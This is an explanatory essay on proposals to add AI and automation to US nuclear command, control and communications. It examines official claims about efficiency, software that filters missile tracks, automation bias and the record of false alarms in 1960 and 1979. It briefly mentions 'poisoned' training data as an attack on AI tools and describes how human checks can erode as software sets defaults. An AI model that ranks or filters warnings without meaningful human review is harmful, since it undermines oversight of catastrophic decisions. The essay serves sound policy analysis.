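# Military AI and nuclear modernisation: why efficiency arguments for automation in nuclear forces are contested

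## How nuclear forces are commanded and what is being replaced

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. Much of the American system dates from the Cold War, and the United States is now replacing it along with many of the missiles, submarines and bombers it serves. Other nuclear-armed states have their own renewal programmes. Officials argue that automation and artificial intelligence (AI) will make the new equipment faster and more accurate and let fewer people run it. Critics, many of them in arms control organisations, reply that a nuclear command system must above all avoid catastrophic error, and that the people replaced by machines may have been safeguards.

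In official doctrine, nuclear forces exist to deter. Cortino and Murphy, in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe deterrence as preventing an attack by ensuring that any aggressor would face unacceptable consequences. This requires a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. The United States spreads its weapons over a "triad" of launchers: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos, missile-carrying submarines, and bombers. The silos' locations are known, but submarines at sea are very hard to find, so a second strike depends mostly on them. However, Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, points out that submarines are difficult to reach with a message in wartime. Bombers can take off early and, unlike missiles, can be recalled after launch.

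### From a satellite to a launch crew

The American nuclear chain of command links about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, by one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The detailed procedures are secret, but the main steps are public.

When a missile leaves a silo in Russia, its motor burns for the first few minutes of flight, and American infrared satellites detect the heat. Computers on the ground estimate where the missile is going. Radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere can confirm the track only once the missile has climbed above their horizon. That delay matters because the United States relies on "dual phenomenology", which means that two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, should point to the same event. A fault in one kind of sensor is unlikely to appear in the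 other. Hays writes that the Department of Defense issued guidance to this effect after false alarms in 1979 and 1980.

Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly, judge whether the data indicate an attack. NORAD has no nuclear weapons, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) would carry out any nuclear response. Hays traces this division to the Cold War, when planners separated the two jobs to reduce the risk of an automatic or accidental launch.

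If the warning looks serious, the officers call a series of conferences over secure lines. In the first, participants examine the sensor data. As the evidence strengthens, a missile attack conference connects the president with the secretary of defence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and STRATCOM. Participants follow a script to pass on the essential facts quickly and record the president's decision. A military aide who stays close to the president carries the "football", a case that reportedly holds prepared war plans. The president can pick one or, if time allows, ask STRATCOM for an alternative.

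Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, though officers may question whether it is lawful and press for changes. The president proves his identity with codes on a card known as the "biscuit". The Pentagon's command centre, working with STRATCOM, then turns the decision into a short encrypted order called an emergency action message and sends it by several routes at once, including satellites and ordinary radio. To reach submerged submarines, the Navy uses aircraft that trail long antennas and transmit at very low frequencies, which penetrate seawater. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must confirm it and act on it.

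The time available depends on where the missile is launched. The Congressional Research Service gives about 30 minutes for a long-range missile from Russian territory and about half that for one from a submarine near the American coast. For the United States to launch before the warheads land, every step above has to fit into that interval. Some analysts conclude that the president would have less than 10 minutes between hearing of an apparent attack and having to choose a response. In the 30-minute case, that leaves more than 20 minutes for detecting the missile, assessing the data, assembling the conference, sending the order and launching. If those steps still took 20 minutes after a submarine launch, a response would come too late even if the president decided instantly. Everyone in the chain would have to work much faster or accept that the first warheads would land before the United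 States responded. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, called the system "designed for speed and decisiveness" and unsuited to debate.

### Launch on warning and the always/never demand

Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons after sensors detect an attack but before its warheads arrive. The alternatives are to respond after the first detonations or to "ride out" the whole attack before responding. Hays uses "launch under attack" only for a response after the first detonations, whereas the Congressional Research Service uses it for a launch before most of the warheads have landed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* explains that American forces have stood ready since the Cold War to launch promptly on warning if the president authorises it. The United States is deliberately ambiguous about whether a president would do so, and its war plans contain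 elements of all three options.

The case for having the option is based on what a president may lose by waiting until an attack lands. Missiles in silos are fixed targets, so many of them may be destroyed. The president may also lose the means of giving orders, which the Congressional Research Service treats as the more important worry. Submarines considerably weaken the argument about missiles, since they would probably survive and could fire later. They do less to address the loss of command, because a submarine that receives no order is of little use for retaliation.

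Critics of launch on warning argue that it makes war by mistake more likely. American systems produced false warnings several times during the Cold War, and a president who had acted on one within half an hour would have started a nuclear war. Without the option, they say, a president would have to wait for better information. Defenders answer that the president can always wait, and that even today a president and his advisers would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. They add that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence, because the president can choose the response that fits the attack. The two sides disagree largely about how a leader would behave in the minutes after a warning. As far as the public record shows, no American president has had to make this choice during a confirmed large-scale attack, so neither side has much direct evidence.

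The argument rests on what engineers and officers call the always/never rule. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and they must never work otherwise. According to Hays, the military calls the first requirement positive control and the second negative control.

The "always" and "never" requirements can conflict. Permissive action links, the electronic locks on most American nuclear weapons, stop a rogue crew from arming a bomb, but they would also stop a loyal crew that had lost contact with the code holders. Hays notes that the designers meant the locks to slow the process down. Warning systems involve a similar conflict. Waiting for radar to confirm satellite reports guards against false alarms, but an enemy could exploit the wait by disabling the radars first. This makes it hard to judge a proposal only by the time or staff it saves. A faster message link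 may help "always" without weakening "never", while a faster route from sensor to launch order could help "always" but weaken "never".

### The modernisation programmes

The United States is renewing all three legs of the triad and much of NC3 at the same time. The table lists the main replacements. Its entries for satellites and aircraft that serve NC3 follow the Congressional Research Service.

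| Function | In service | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile | Minuteman III | Sentinel |
| Missile submarine | Ohio class | Columbia class |
| Stealth bomber | B-2 Spirit | B-21 Raider |
| Infrared warning satellites | Space-Based Infrared System | Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared, as a "bridge" to many more satellites in low and medium orbits |
| Protected communications satellites | Advanced Extremely High Frequency | Evolved Strategic Satcom |
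| Flying command centre for the president | E-4B | E-4C |
| Aircraft that relay orders to submarines | E-6B Mercury | E-130J Phoenix II |

The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) puts the cost of operating, sustaining and modernising the whole force at $946 billion over ten years, 25% more than the office estimated in 2023. Of this, $357 billion pays for running current and future forces, $309 billion for new delivery systems and their weapons, $72 billion for the weapons laboratories and factories, and $79 billion for modernising command, communications and early warning (NC3). The remaining $129 billion is an allowance for costs above what the departments have budgeted. Some sources give a larger figure for NC3, $154 billion, which includes the cost of keeping existing systems running. Modernising NC3 accounts for about 8% of the $946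 billion, but most of the dispute about AI concerns that part.

Even so, the total is probably too low, because it leaves out an 81% overrun on the Sentinel missile, as Landay reported for Reuters. The Pentagon at first expected Sentinel to cost about $77.7 billion, but in July 2024 it put the cost of a restructured programme at $140.9 billion. Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026) attributes the increase largely to the silos and launch control centres, which are spread over thousands of miles of the Great Plains. The Air Force has since dropped its plan to convert the old silos and intends to build new ones, according to The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos*. It now promises a first capability in the early 2030s instead of 2029. There was still no new cost estimate when Aviation Week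 published *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*.

Russia is replacing Soviet-era missiles and submarines with newer ones such as the Yars and Sarmat missiles and the Borei-class submarine, and it has launched new warning satellites. China is expanding its nuclear forces as well as renewing them, with new silos, missiles and submarines and its own early-warning network. Hays expects it to become a nuclear near peer of Russia and the United States. Britain is building four Dreadnought-class submarines and developing a new warhead. France has begun work on a new generation of missile submarines and a new air-launched nuclear missile.

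The move from analogue to digital equipment is the most important change for the argument about automation. Many parts of American NC3 run on old analogue technology, which is slow and hard to connect but gives hackers less to attack. Digital replacements can share data and accept new software. The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026) describes Sentinel as a new architecture for missile, launch system and command infrastructure that the service can adapt later. Once such equipment is in place, adding an AI program may require only a software update, rather than a new satellite or silo that would attract Congress's attention.

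The current warning satellites are few, expensive and vulnerable, and each has passed a strict certification that it will behave as intended under attack. Their successors will include many cheaper satellites whose data vary in quality, and some may feed the warning system without that certification. Hays asks how much weight officers should give to such data. He suggests that a report from the present infrared satellites might be enough on its own to wake the president. It is less obvious what a dozen weaker, partly conflicting reports should trigger, and the designers of any software that merges them will have to decide.

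### What machines already do

Computers have been used in nuclear warning almost from the start. In the 1950s the United States began to build the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a computer network that combined radar reports of approaching bombers. According to Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, early-warning systems still apply fixed rules to satellite and radar readings, identify a launch, calculate its path and pass the result to people who check it. Machines also encode and relay messages, monitor equipment for faults and guide missiles after launch. In the American system, people still assess the attack, choose the response and act on the order.

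"Automation" covers several technologies that fail in different ways. In a rule-based system, programmers write the instructions, for example that a heat source of a certain brightness on a certain path counts as a missile. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace an error to the rule that caused it. The weakness of such a system is that it may mishandle situations its programmers did not foresee. Mishra and Reiner report that nuclear planners have favoured transparent and predictable programs of this sort.

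In machine learning, engineers supply examples, and the program adjusts itself until it can sort new cases in a similar way. Deep learning, the most powerful version, passes data through many layers of artificial neurons. It recognises images and signals well, but even its designers often cannot say why it classified a particular reading as it did. Its performance also depends on whether new cases resemble the examples it was trained on. Militaries use machine learning to predict equipment failures, a task with plenty of past examples. NORAD has gone further with Pathfinder, a tool that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture for its operators.

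Large language models are machine-learning systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including analysis and recommendations. One could summarise intelligence reports for a conference or draft response options for a commander. Unlike a rule-based tracker, a language model may give different answers to the same question, and its wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones.

The word "AI" often hides these differences. Mishra and Reiner count rule-based programs as AI, so they can say that AI has been part of nuclear operations for decades. This is true on their definition, but it offers little reassurance about language models, which are a different technology from the programs used over those decades. Software that sorts information, assesses threats or drafts options for a human who decides is called decision support, whichever technique it uses.

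Three terms describe the role of people in such systems. A system with a human *in* the loop cannot act without human authorisation. An American missile crew, for example, needs an order that began with the president. A system with a human *on* the loop acts by itself, but a person can stop it. An example would be software that sent mobile missile launchers out of their garrisons as soon as satellite data indicated an attack, while a commander watched and could halt them. A system with humans *out of* the loop acts without anyone taking part. An example would be a "dead hand" that fired automatically once sensors registered nuclear explosions and the leadership stopped answering.

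These terms apply to single functions, and one arsenal can combine them. Warning software calculates a missile's track without human approval, while launching a weapon requires the president's order. The president is in the loop by any definition, but programs may have sorted, ranked or discarded much of the data before he sees any of it, and he would have less than 10 minutes to ask what was left out.

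## The efficiency claims in official documents, and where they lead

The efficiency argument is that automation lets nuclear forces do a task faster, more cheaply, with fewer people or with fewer errors. American officials have made it in speeches, testimony to Congress and requests to contractors, often combining several claims about speed, the volume of sensor data, staffing and maintenance, accuracy, and resilience to cyberattack. These are easier to assess separately because each concerns a different job that somebody now does.

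Many of the statements come from General Anthony Cotton, who took over STRATCOM in December 2022. The host of *PONI Live Debate* (2025), an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, summed up Cotton's vision as using new technology to "increase efficiencies in the nuclear enterprise". *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (2025), given to a Senate subcommittee, divides NC3 into three parts. "Detect" covers the satellites, radars and intelligence that give warning. "Decide" covers the systems that give the president and his advisers time to consider options, and "Direct" covers the links that carry the order. Officials have suggested uses for AI in all three.

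### Speed

Cotton told the senators that STRATCOM will use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He had been more specific at CSIS in November 2024, in remarks quoted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). If a president told him what he wanted done, Cotton would rather offer options in "a couple of minutes" than ask for a couple of hours. He wants to automate planning, in which staff officers gather intelligence, find out which forces are available and work out how to do what the president wants. He named intelligence products and the status of his forces as places where AI could save time, and insisted that he did not mean automating the decision itself.

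A job that takes hours cannot be done during the half-hour flight of a missile from Russia, so Cotton's tool would save time mainly in a slower crisis, such as a regional war in which one side had used a single nuclear weapon. If it worked in two minutes, it would also add a new capability: it could give a president under attack newly drafted options, where today the president would mostly have to pick from the prepared plans in the nuclear football. Some of the time saved would be time that people now spend checking.

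Major General Ty Neuman made a different claim about speed at an Air Force and Space Force panel in 2025. Neuman directed plans and requirements at Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the ICBMs and bombers. He called speed "probably the most critical thing" and proposed that AI, rather than a communications operator, choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces. He argued that no operator could choose well once signals were travelling in a hundred directions and an enemy had compromised some of them. The Pentagon already deals with part of this problem by sending a launch order over several routes at once. Neuman did not explain whether the software would add to that practice or replace it. If it replaced it, the order would depend on a single route and could be lost if that route failed.

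### The volume of sensor data

Much of the case for speed depends on a forecast that there will be too much data for people to process. Neuman expects this of the new digital systems, and Cotton said at CSIS that terabytes would otherwise "hit the floor" unused. Cotton (2024), in *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, told an audience of military IT specialists that AI would help by "processing vast amounts of data". He complained of two obstacles, incompatible formats and long waits for "authority to operate", the formal approval that a military computer system is secure enough to run. The incompatible formats are simply a nuisance, but part of the wait is the time a security review takes, so shortening it could mean checking less.

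The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology for the armed forces, is trying to buy a tool for this problem, called the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. It gave companies until 24 September 2026 to respond. The unit wants software that merges live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor feeds, geographic data and classified intelligence reports, and finds patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". The software must produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It must normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute but cope with bursts of about 5 gigabytes, roughly 200 times as much. It would take over analysts' work of comparing separate feeds and recognising when they show the same object. The unit also wants faster attribution, which means linking an event to a particular country,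 weapon or pattern of behaviour.

The unit presents this as a project on space and missile threats in general. But the infrared satellites that would warn of a nuclear attack also monitor conventional missiles, so a tool bought for one purpose can affect the other. Agahi (2026) makes the connection to nuclear warning in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy organisation in Washington.

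Five seconds is a tiny part of a missile's flight. Before the president decides, people spend much of the time questioning the data and one another, so displaying the data faster would not, on its own, give him much more time. He would gain several minutes only if officers shortened their own assessment, presumably because they trusted the merged picture enough to ask fewer questions about it.

Merging data also complicates dual phenomenology, the requirement for two different kinds of sensor to agree. Suppose an officer sees one alert marked "94% confidence". The officer needs to know whether that figure rests on a satellite and a radar that agree, or on a very strong satellite signal with no radar confirmation. The Defense Innovation Unit asks for transparent reasoning and a record of where each piece of data came from, which would help if the officer had time to read it. It also asks for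 "high-confidence notifications" about closely spaced objects when the data are degraded, although a careful analyst would often report low confidence in those conditions.

### Staffing and maintenance

Officials talk more about saving time than about needing fewer people. Cotton urged his audience to move away from "manual entry or hand-jamming efforts", in which people type data into one system after another. Automating this would remove a clerical step and the mistakes people make when copying figures. In *Hydra*, a separate 2026 request for software to command space forces, the Defense Innovation Unit similarly blames reliance on "manual coordination" for delay.

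On the same panel as Neuman, Colonel Ryan Rose of Space Systems Command, which buys and maintains equipment for the Space Force, proposed using AI to analyse past records so that upkeep could be "proactively manage[d]" and unexpected interruptions reduced. Technicians would spend less time on routine inspections and on finding faults after a breakdown. This could be useful for old equipment, but even when software predicts that a part will fail, somebody still has to make the replacement. Cotton testified that 98% of Minuteman III missiles were ready for their mission, but he was worried about ageing, obsolete parts and shortfalls in upkeep.

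Neither Cotton nor Rose estimated how many of STRATCOM's nearly 41,000 military, civilian and contract staff the new tools would make unnecessary. Cotton asked for more staff, telling the Senate that STRATCOM needs data scientists who know AI and can work at several levels of secrecy. Such people are hard to find, and he had admitted in his speech that the military cannot match industry salaries. Automation may therefore replace some routine work with a dependence on a few specialists. An operator who no longer enters data by hand may also lose a chance to notice that a figure looks odd.

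### Accuracy

The most detailed claim about accuracy concerns software that sorts real missile tracks from false ones. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reported for the Space Force that its personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These false alarms are sensor detections that an operator examines and dismisses, and very few go further up the chain of command. If both figures describe the same stream of data, only about five of the 6,500 events are real.

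Northrop Grumman, the contractor, uses machine learning on past satellite data to tell real tracks from false ones. The program compares dozens of features, such as motion, speed and altitude. In a trial on more than 100,000 recorded tracks, Sodders reported, it could cut false tracks by 80% "without discarding any real-world events". Northrop Grumman's own *Ground Systems* gives the cut as 70%, which would leave 50% more false tracks than an 80% cut. Even with an 80% cut, operators would still see about 240 false tracks for every real one.

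For nuclear warning, the more important result is that the program discarded no real event. The strength of this evidence depends on how many real events the trial contained, which Sodders does not give. If the mix matched daily operations, only about 83 of the 100,000 tracks would be real. By a statistical rule of thumb, when *n* trials produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. With 83 real tracks, that limit is 3.6%, or about one missed missile in 28. The limit would be much lower if the engineers had deliberately included more real launches.

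Missing one missile out of hundreds would hardly matter in a large attack, but a program that misreads one missile of an unfamiliar type may misread all of them. John Stengel, the Northrop director in charge, told C4ISRNET that engineers must add new foreign weapons to the training data as they appear. Tests on past missile tracks are least informative about a weapon's first use, and they cannot include a nuclear missile attack, because none has ever happened.

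Stengel and the Space Force describe the operator's role somewhat differently. According to Stengel, the program will mark a track as doubtful but still show it to the operator, who decides. Sodders writes of reducing the number of false events "presented to operators". Anita McCorvey, who led the winning team at Space Systems Command, wanted to cut what operators have to read and evaluate until "all they have to do is make the final decision". Showing operators every doubtful track saves less labour than removing those tracks first, but it lets them correct mistakes they might otherwise never learn of. A design could combine the two, for example by putting rejected tracks in a separate list, though an operator with hundreds of other tracks to examine might seldom open it.

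Agahi describes two further ways AI might improve accuracy. A program could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest a faulty instrument. The second use could help nuclear safety by giving officers a reason to doubt a warning. She also points out that detecting a launch differs from deciding whether it is a threat. The same missile might be part of a test or an attack, and officers need to know the political and military situation to tell which.

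### Resilience to cyberattack

The move to digital equipment creates some of the need for better defences against hackers. In his testimony, Cotton describes a programme, ordered by Congress and led by STRATCOM, to monitor nuclear command networks more closely. Its purpose is "to detect attempted intrusions and prevent unauthorized access", and he wants AI to help with awareness and "timely response". At present analysts search records of network traffic, judge whether anything unusual is an attack and decide how to respond. Software would speed up the search and perhaps the judgement.

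The Washington Times (2025) reported a similar concern from Cotton's successor, Admiral Correll, who warned a congressional committee about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Correll also said these systems had become more secure over the previous two years, an improvement that many measures besides AI could explain.

The case for automating cyber defence is good, since network attacks can spread faster than people can read. The risk depends on what the software is allowed to do when it detects a possible attack. If it only alerts an analyst, a mistake wastes some of the analyst's attention. If it can disconnect a suspicious computer, a mistake could cut a link that the president needs, and an enemy who understood the program might trigger this deliberately. Such disconnections would help prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons but make it less certain that the weapons could always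 be used when ordered. An AI tool also gives attackers a new target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024) lists among the known risks "poisoned" data, which an attacker has altered to mislead the program.

### From sorting data to setting the default

None of these officials proposes letting a machine order a launch. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for nuclear matters, told the 2025 panel that a human, the president, would always make that decision. Most critics accept that officials mean this, but they worry about what happens as tools take over more of the work that leads up to the president's choice.

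The process can begin when a program like Northrop's labels some tracks as probably false and operators concentrate on the rest. Operators still decide which events to report, but if they stop looking at the rejected tracks, the program's labels in practice determine which ones are ignored. A shortage of staff or a long run of correct labels would be enough to cause this, without anyone ordering it.

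Ranking alerts is a small step from sorting them, because a program that labels a track as real or false usually calculates a score that can also put the alerts in order. The Defense Innovation Unit wants "confidence-scored alerts" for its missile-threat software. An officer with 40 alerts will probably read the top few first and may read no others if rushed. Attribution goes further than ranking, because an alert that names a country already contains part of the judgement about whether an attack is under way.

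*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues for using AI to help draft options. Peters proposes using AI models of Chinese leaders and forces to estimate how China would respond to each American strike. In his hypothetical example, the United States destroys a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. The model estimates a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii. In another example, a commander ordered to carry out a limited nuclear strike uses the model to compare the risk of all-out nuclear war across several options. Peters wants the results to be one input among others and says humans should never give up the choice of action or targets.

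Nobody can check such percentages in the usual way. A meteorologist can take all the days on which she forecast a 68% chance of rain and count how often it rained, but there is no comparable series of American strikes on Chinese bases. Peters argues that if AI can predict an adversary's reaction better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. The condition is reasonable, but he also describes the situations as "largely unprecedented", so there is little evidence to test whether AI meets it. Trials on conventional crises would help somewhat, as long as leaders behave similarly when nuclear weapons are involved.

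Finally, the default, meaning the option that goes ahead or stands at the top of the list unless somebody objects, can make one choice much easier than the others even though the commander keeps full authority. Suppose a model ranks three strikes and gives the first the lowest risk of escalation. The commander may choose the third, but he would have to explain within minutes why he preferred an option with a worse score, while choosing the first needs no explanation. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias.

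The default can also be part of the software's design. The Defense Innovation Unit wants alerts that can support analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop or fully automated work, and it wants direct connections to "automated command-and-control" systems. A buyer could therefore change the human's role later by changing a setting. That flexibility makes sense for defence against conventional missiles, where a crew may have only seconds to respond. It also means that an initial promise about how people will use the tool may not hold in five years.

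Errors can accumulate along this route, because each program works from the previous one's output. If four programs are each correct 99 times out of 100, and their errors are independent, all four are correct only about 96 times out of 100. A missile track that the first program discards will not reappear in the options that the fourth one drafts. A Northrop manager quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine describes NC3 as hundreds of individual systems, so many such connections are possible. Cotton recognised the danger in his 2024 speech, calling for research into "cascading effects of AI models", unexpected behaviour, and the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes".

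Neuman's remarks show how hard it may be to keep the human check meaningful. He said that AI is only as good as its data, that corrupt data cannot be detected from the output, and that a human must therefore stay in the loop. The human's task, he said, was to "make sure that the data that's being transmitted is exactly right". But the argument for AI was that there would be too much data for people to process. An operator can check a short order against a code, but to check the merged output of many sensors, the operator would need other information and time to consult it.

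Defenders of automation can fairly reply that human staff already sort reports, rank threats and draft options, and that the war plans in the nuclear football are a default that officers wrote long ago. Presidents have never seen the raw data. Software might even leave a clearer record of how it reached a recommendation than a tired staff officer would. This is a strong argument against the idea that automation would spoil a previously independent presidential judgement. But a president can ask a staff officer what was left out and how sure the officer is, and different officers may disagree with one another. If all the staff rely on the same program, they may all repeat its mistake and take their agreement for confirmation.

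One step also need not lead to the next. Public documents describe sorting and ranking as projects the Pentagon is buying or trying to buy. Cotton has stated faster drafting of options as an aim, and Peters's comparison of nuclear strikes is a proposal from outside the government. At each point officials could stop or require an independent human assessment. Cotton promised the Senate a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing" the president as well as for carrying out his orders, though he did not say which actions count.

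### Where an error would matter

A ban on all AI in nuclear forces would also cover software that schedules repairs. Two questions help to distinguish such uses from more dangerous ones: what could an undetected mistake do, and how often would ordinary events expose it? The table applies these questions to the uses described above.

| Use | What an undetected error could do | How often events would test the software |
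|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment failures | Waste a repair visit, or let a part fail | Often, since parts break or keep working |
| Detecting intruders on networks | Miss an attack, or block a link that forces need | Often for ordinary intrusions, rarely for a skilled state attacker |
| Choosing routes for messages | Delay an order, or send it through a compromised link | Regularly in exercises, never in a nuclear war |
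| Filtering missile tracks | Hide a launch, or add weight to a false one | Every month for ordinary launches, never for a nuclear attack |
| Comparing strike options | Lead a commander to misjudge the enemy's response | Almost never |

Automation is easiest to accept in maintenance, because technicians soon find out whether a prediction was right and a second component can usually take over if the first one fails. There is still some risk, since a wrong prediction about a warning radar could leave a gap in coverage during a crisis. Automation in planning is harder to judge because the time available for review varies. Officers have weeks to review the result when software checks a war plan for arithmetical errors in peacetime, but they might have two minutes when they use the same software in a crisis.

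Claims about missile defence need care when applied to nuclear command. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) attributes the demand for AI to the strain on operators in conflicts such as those with Ukraine and Iran, who must quickly decide where to use scarce and expensive interceptors. Space Systems Command also says that AI is necessary to counter the speed and manoeuvrability of new missiles. It can be sensible for a missile defence crew to act quickly on weak evidence, because firing at a false target usually wastes an interceptor, while failing to fire at a real one may mean losing a city. For a president considering a nuclear launch in response to a warning, acting on weak evidence may be a worse mistake than failing to act.

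### How pressing the need is

Cotton describes the existing command system as reliable. He told the Senate that the network serving the ICBMs "guarantees receipt of emergency action messages from the President", and he said in his 2024 speech that NC3 as a whole "remains assured, reliable, and resilient". He is concerned about ageing equipment and the threats of the coming decades. Those concerns support replacing radios, aircraft and satellites before they wear out. Officials often present modernisation and AI together, but the need for new equipment does not by itself show that the equipment needs AI. Cotton's assurances are also not an independent test of the current system, because a commander has a reason to praise it in public when enemies are listening.

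AI in nuclear operations is for now "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, Scharre and Depp (2026) told the website War on the Rocks in June 2026, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. The two analysts, who had written about the subject in 2024, saw some progress, for example in the security of nuclear command networks, but found the department concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This weakens any claim that the United States is hurrying to automate nuclear command. It is weaker evidence against gradual automation, because a general tool for missile warning or planning can come to be used in nuclear operations even if no one has made nuclear AI a priority.

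Officials also say that rivals leave them no choice. Neuman told the panel that if the military did not consider AI, "we're going to lose". Cotton said in his speech that adversaries are advancing their AI and that the United States must keep its lead, but he gave no example from a nuclear command system. His 2025 testimony describes Chinese and Russian missiles, submarines and bombers in some detail, with numbers for several, but does not say that either country's nuclear command has any AI tools. This is weak evidence of Chinese or Russian restraint, because an unclassified statement may omit what intelligence agencies know. But readers cannot judge the argument from competition on what Cotton has made public.

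China has at least taken a public position. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not a party to that statement. Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step that leaves much work to do. Statements about the final decision, whether Chinese or American, reveal little about how each country's officers process warning data or plan strikes.

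### Who has measured the savings

The figures for false tracks come from the Space Force, which sponsored the software, and from the company developing it, and both have good reasons to report success. In the accounts quoted here, neither cites a test by an outside body, and Cotton and the officers on the panel named no audit to support the savings they expected. Three American bodies could provide such a check. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress, the Congressional Budget Office estimates costs, and the Pentagon has its own office for operational testing. C4ISRNET quotes the GAO's count of more than 685 AI-related projects in the department, but that count does not measure hours saved or errors avoided. The Congressional Budget Office's $79 billion for modernising NC3 is a cost estimate, and most of that spending would be necessary with or without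 AI.

A report by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, concludes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI "remain untested". The report covers military AI in general, so it does not establish whether claims about nuclear command have been tested, and the results of some such tests may be secret. It still warns against treating a promise in a speech as a measured result. The Defense Innovation Unit evidently wants more than promises for its own project. According to Military Times, bidders should demonstrate "significant speed and accuracy improvements" over existing systems.

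Official statements and contract notices are good evidence of what officials want and where they are putting money. The sums can be small. The false-track project, for example, had a budget of $5.4 million. Sodders quotes McCorvey as being pleased that prize money had let her team avoid the Pentagon's long budget process. Avoiding that process is efficient, but it also means less outside scrutiny.

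Showing that the software works would take other evidence. For the false-track program, testers would need to publish how many real launches the trial included and how the program handled missile types absent from its training data. They would also need to time the whole process, including the human steps, because displaying a track five seconds sooner saves no time if officers then spend an extra minute working out why the program displayed it.

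## The record of false alarms and automated retaliation

Critics of automation rely heavily on the record of false alarms, in which warning systems indicated an attack, or something that looked like one, and people decided that none was taking place. These cases are the nearest substitute for testing warning equipment and its operators in a real nuclear attack. Official inquiries and declassified papers describe the American alarms in some detail, but accounts of the Soviet and Russian ones depend largely on what participants said afterwards.

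### Moonrise at Thule, 1960

In 1960 a new American radar at Thule, Greenland, began scanning for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. On 5 October it reported a massive attack to NORAD with 99.9% certainty (Wright, *The Moon and Nuclear War*, 2015).

The radar had picked up the rising moon. A radar uses the time a pulse takes to return to calculate an object's distance, and the designers had planned for missiles a few thousand miles away. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, and by then the radar had sent more pulses. The computer matched the echo to one of these later pulses and calculated a much shorter distance. The 99.9% figure presumably measured how well the signals fitted the program's description of a missile, so it could not account for a source that the programmers had left out.

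According to Time's *television actuals*, which describes a broadcast re-creation of the night, more than a hundred objects appeared on the screens. The computers gave no launch or impact points, and the NORAD commander concluded that the objects were not missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was also in New York, so he was unlikely to order an attack on the United States then. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* reports that bombers stood ready on their runways while air bases waited for orders. The accounts give no exact duration, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, says that officers quickly recognised the mistake.

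### A simulated attack on live screens, 1979

In the early hours of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled the bombers and ICBMs, showed a mass Soviet attack. NORAD had been running test software on the computers that also handled real warnings, and the simulated missiles somehow reached the live display.

NORAD never managed to reproduce the failure behind the false alarm, and its commander was unsure whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. Many accounts, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, attribute the failure to a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive calls that story a distortion.

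The most detailed timetable is in a report by Harold Brown, the secretary of defence. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, forwarded it to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with a covering memo, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed contradictions. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and had detected nothing. The infrared satellites had detected no launches either. Officers could make this comparison because satellites and some radars sent data straight to the other command posts as well as through NORAD. By Brown's account, they dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. In the meantime, air defence fighters had taken off, as had the president's flying command post without him,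 but no nuclear-armed aircraft moved.

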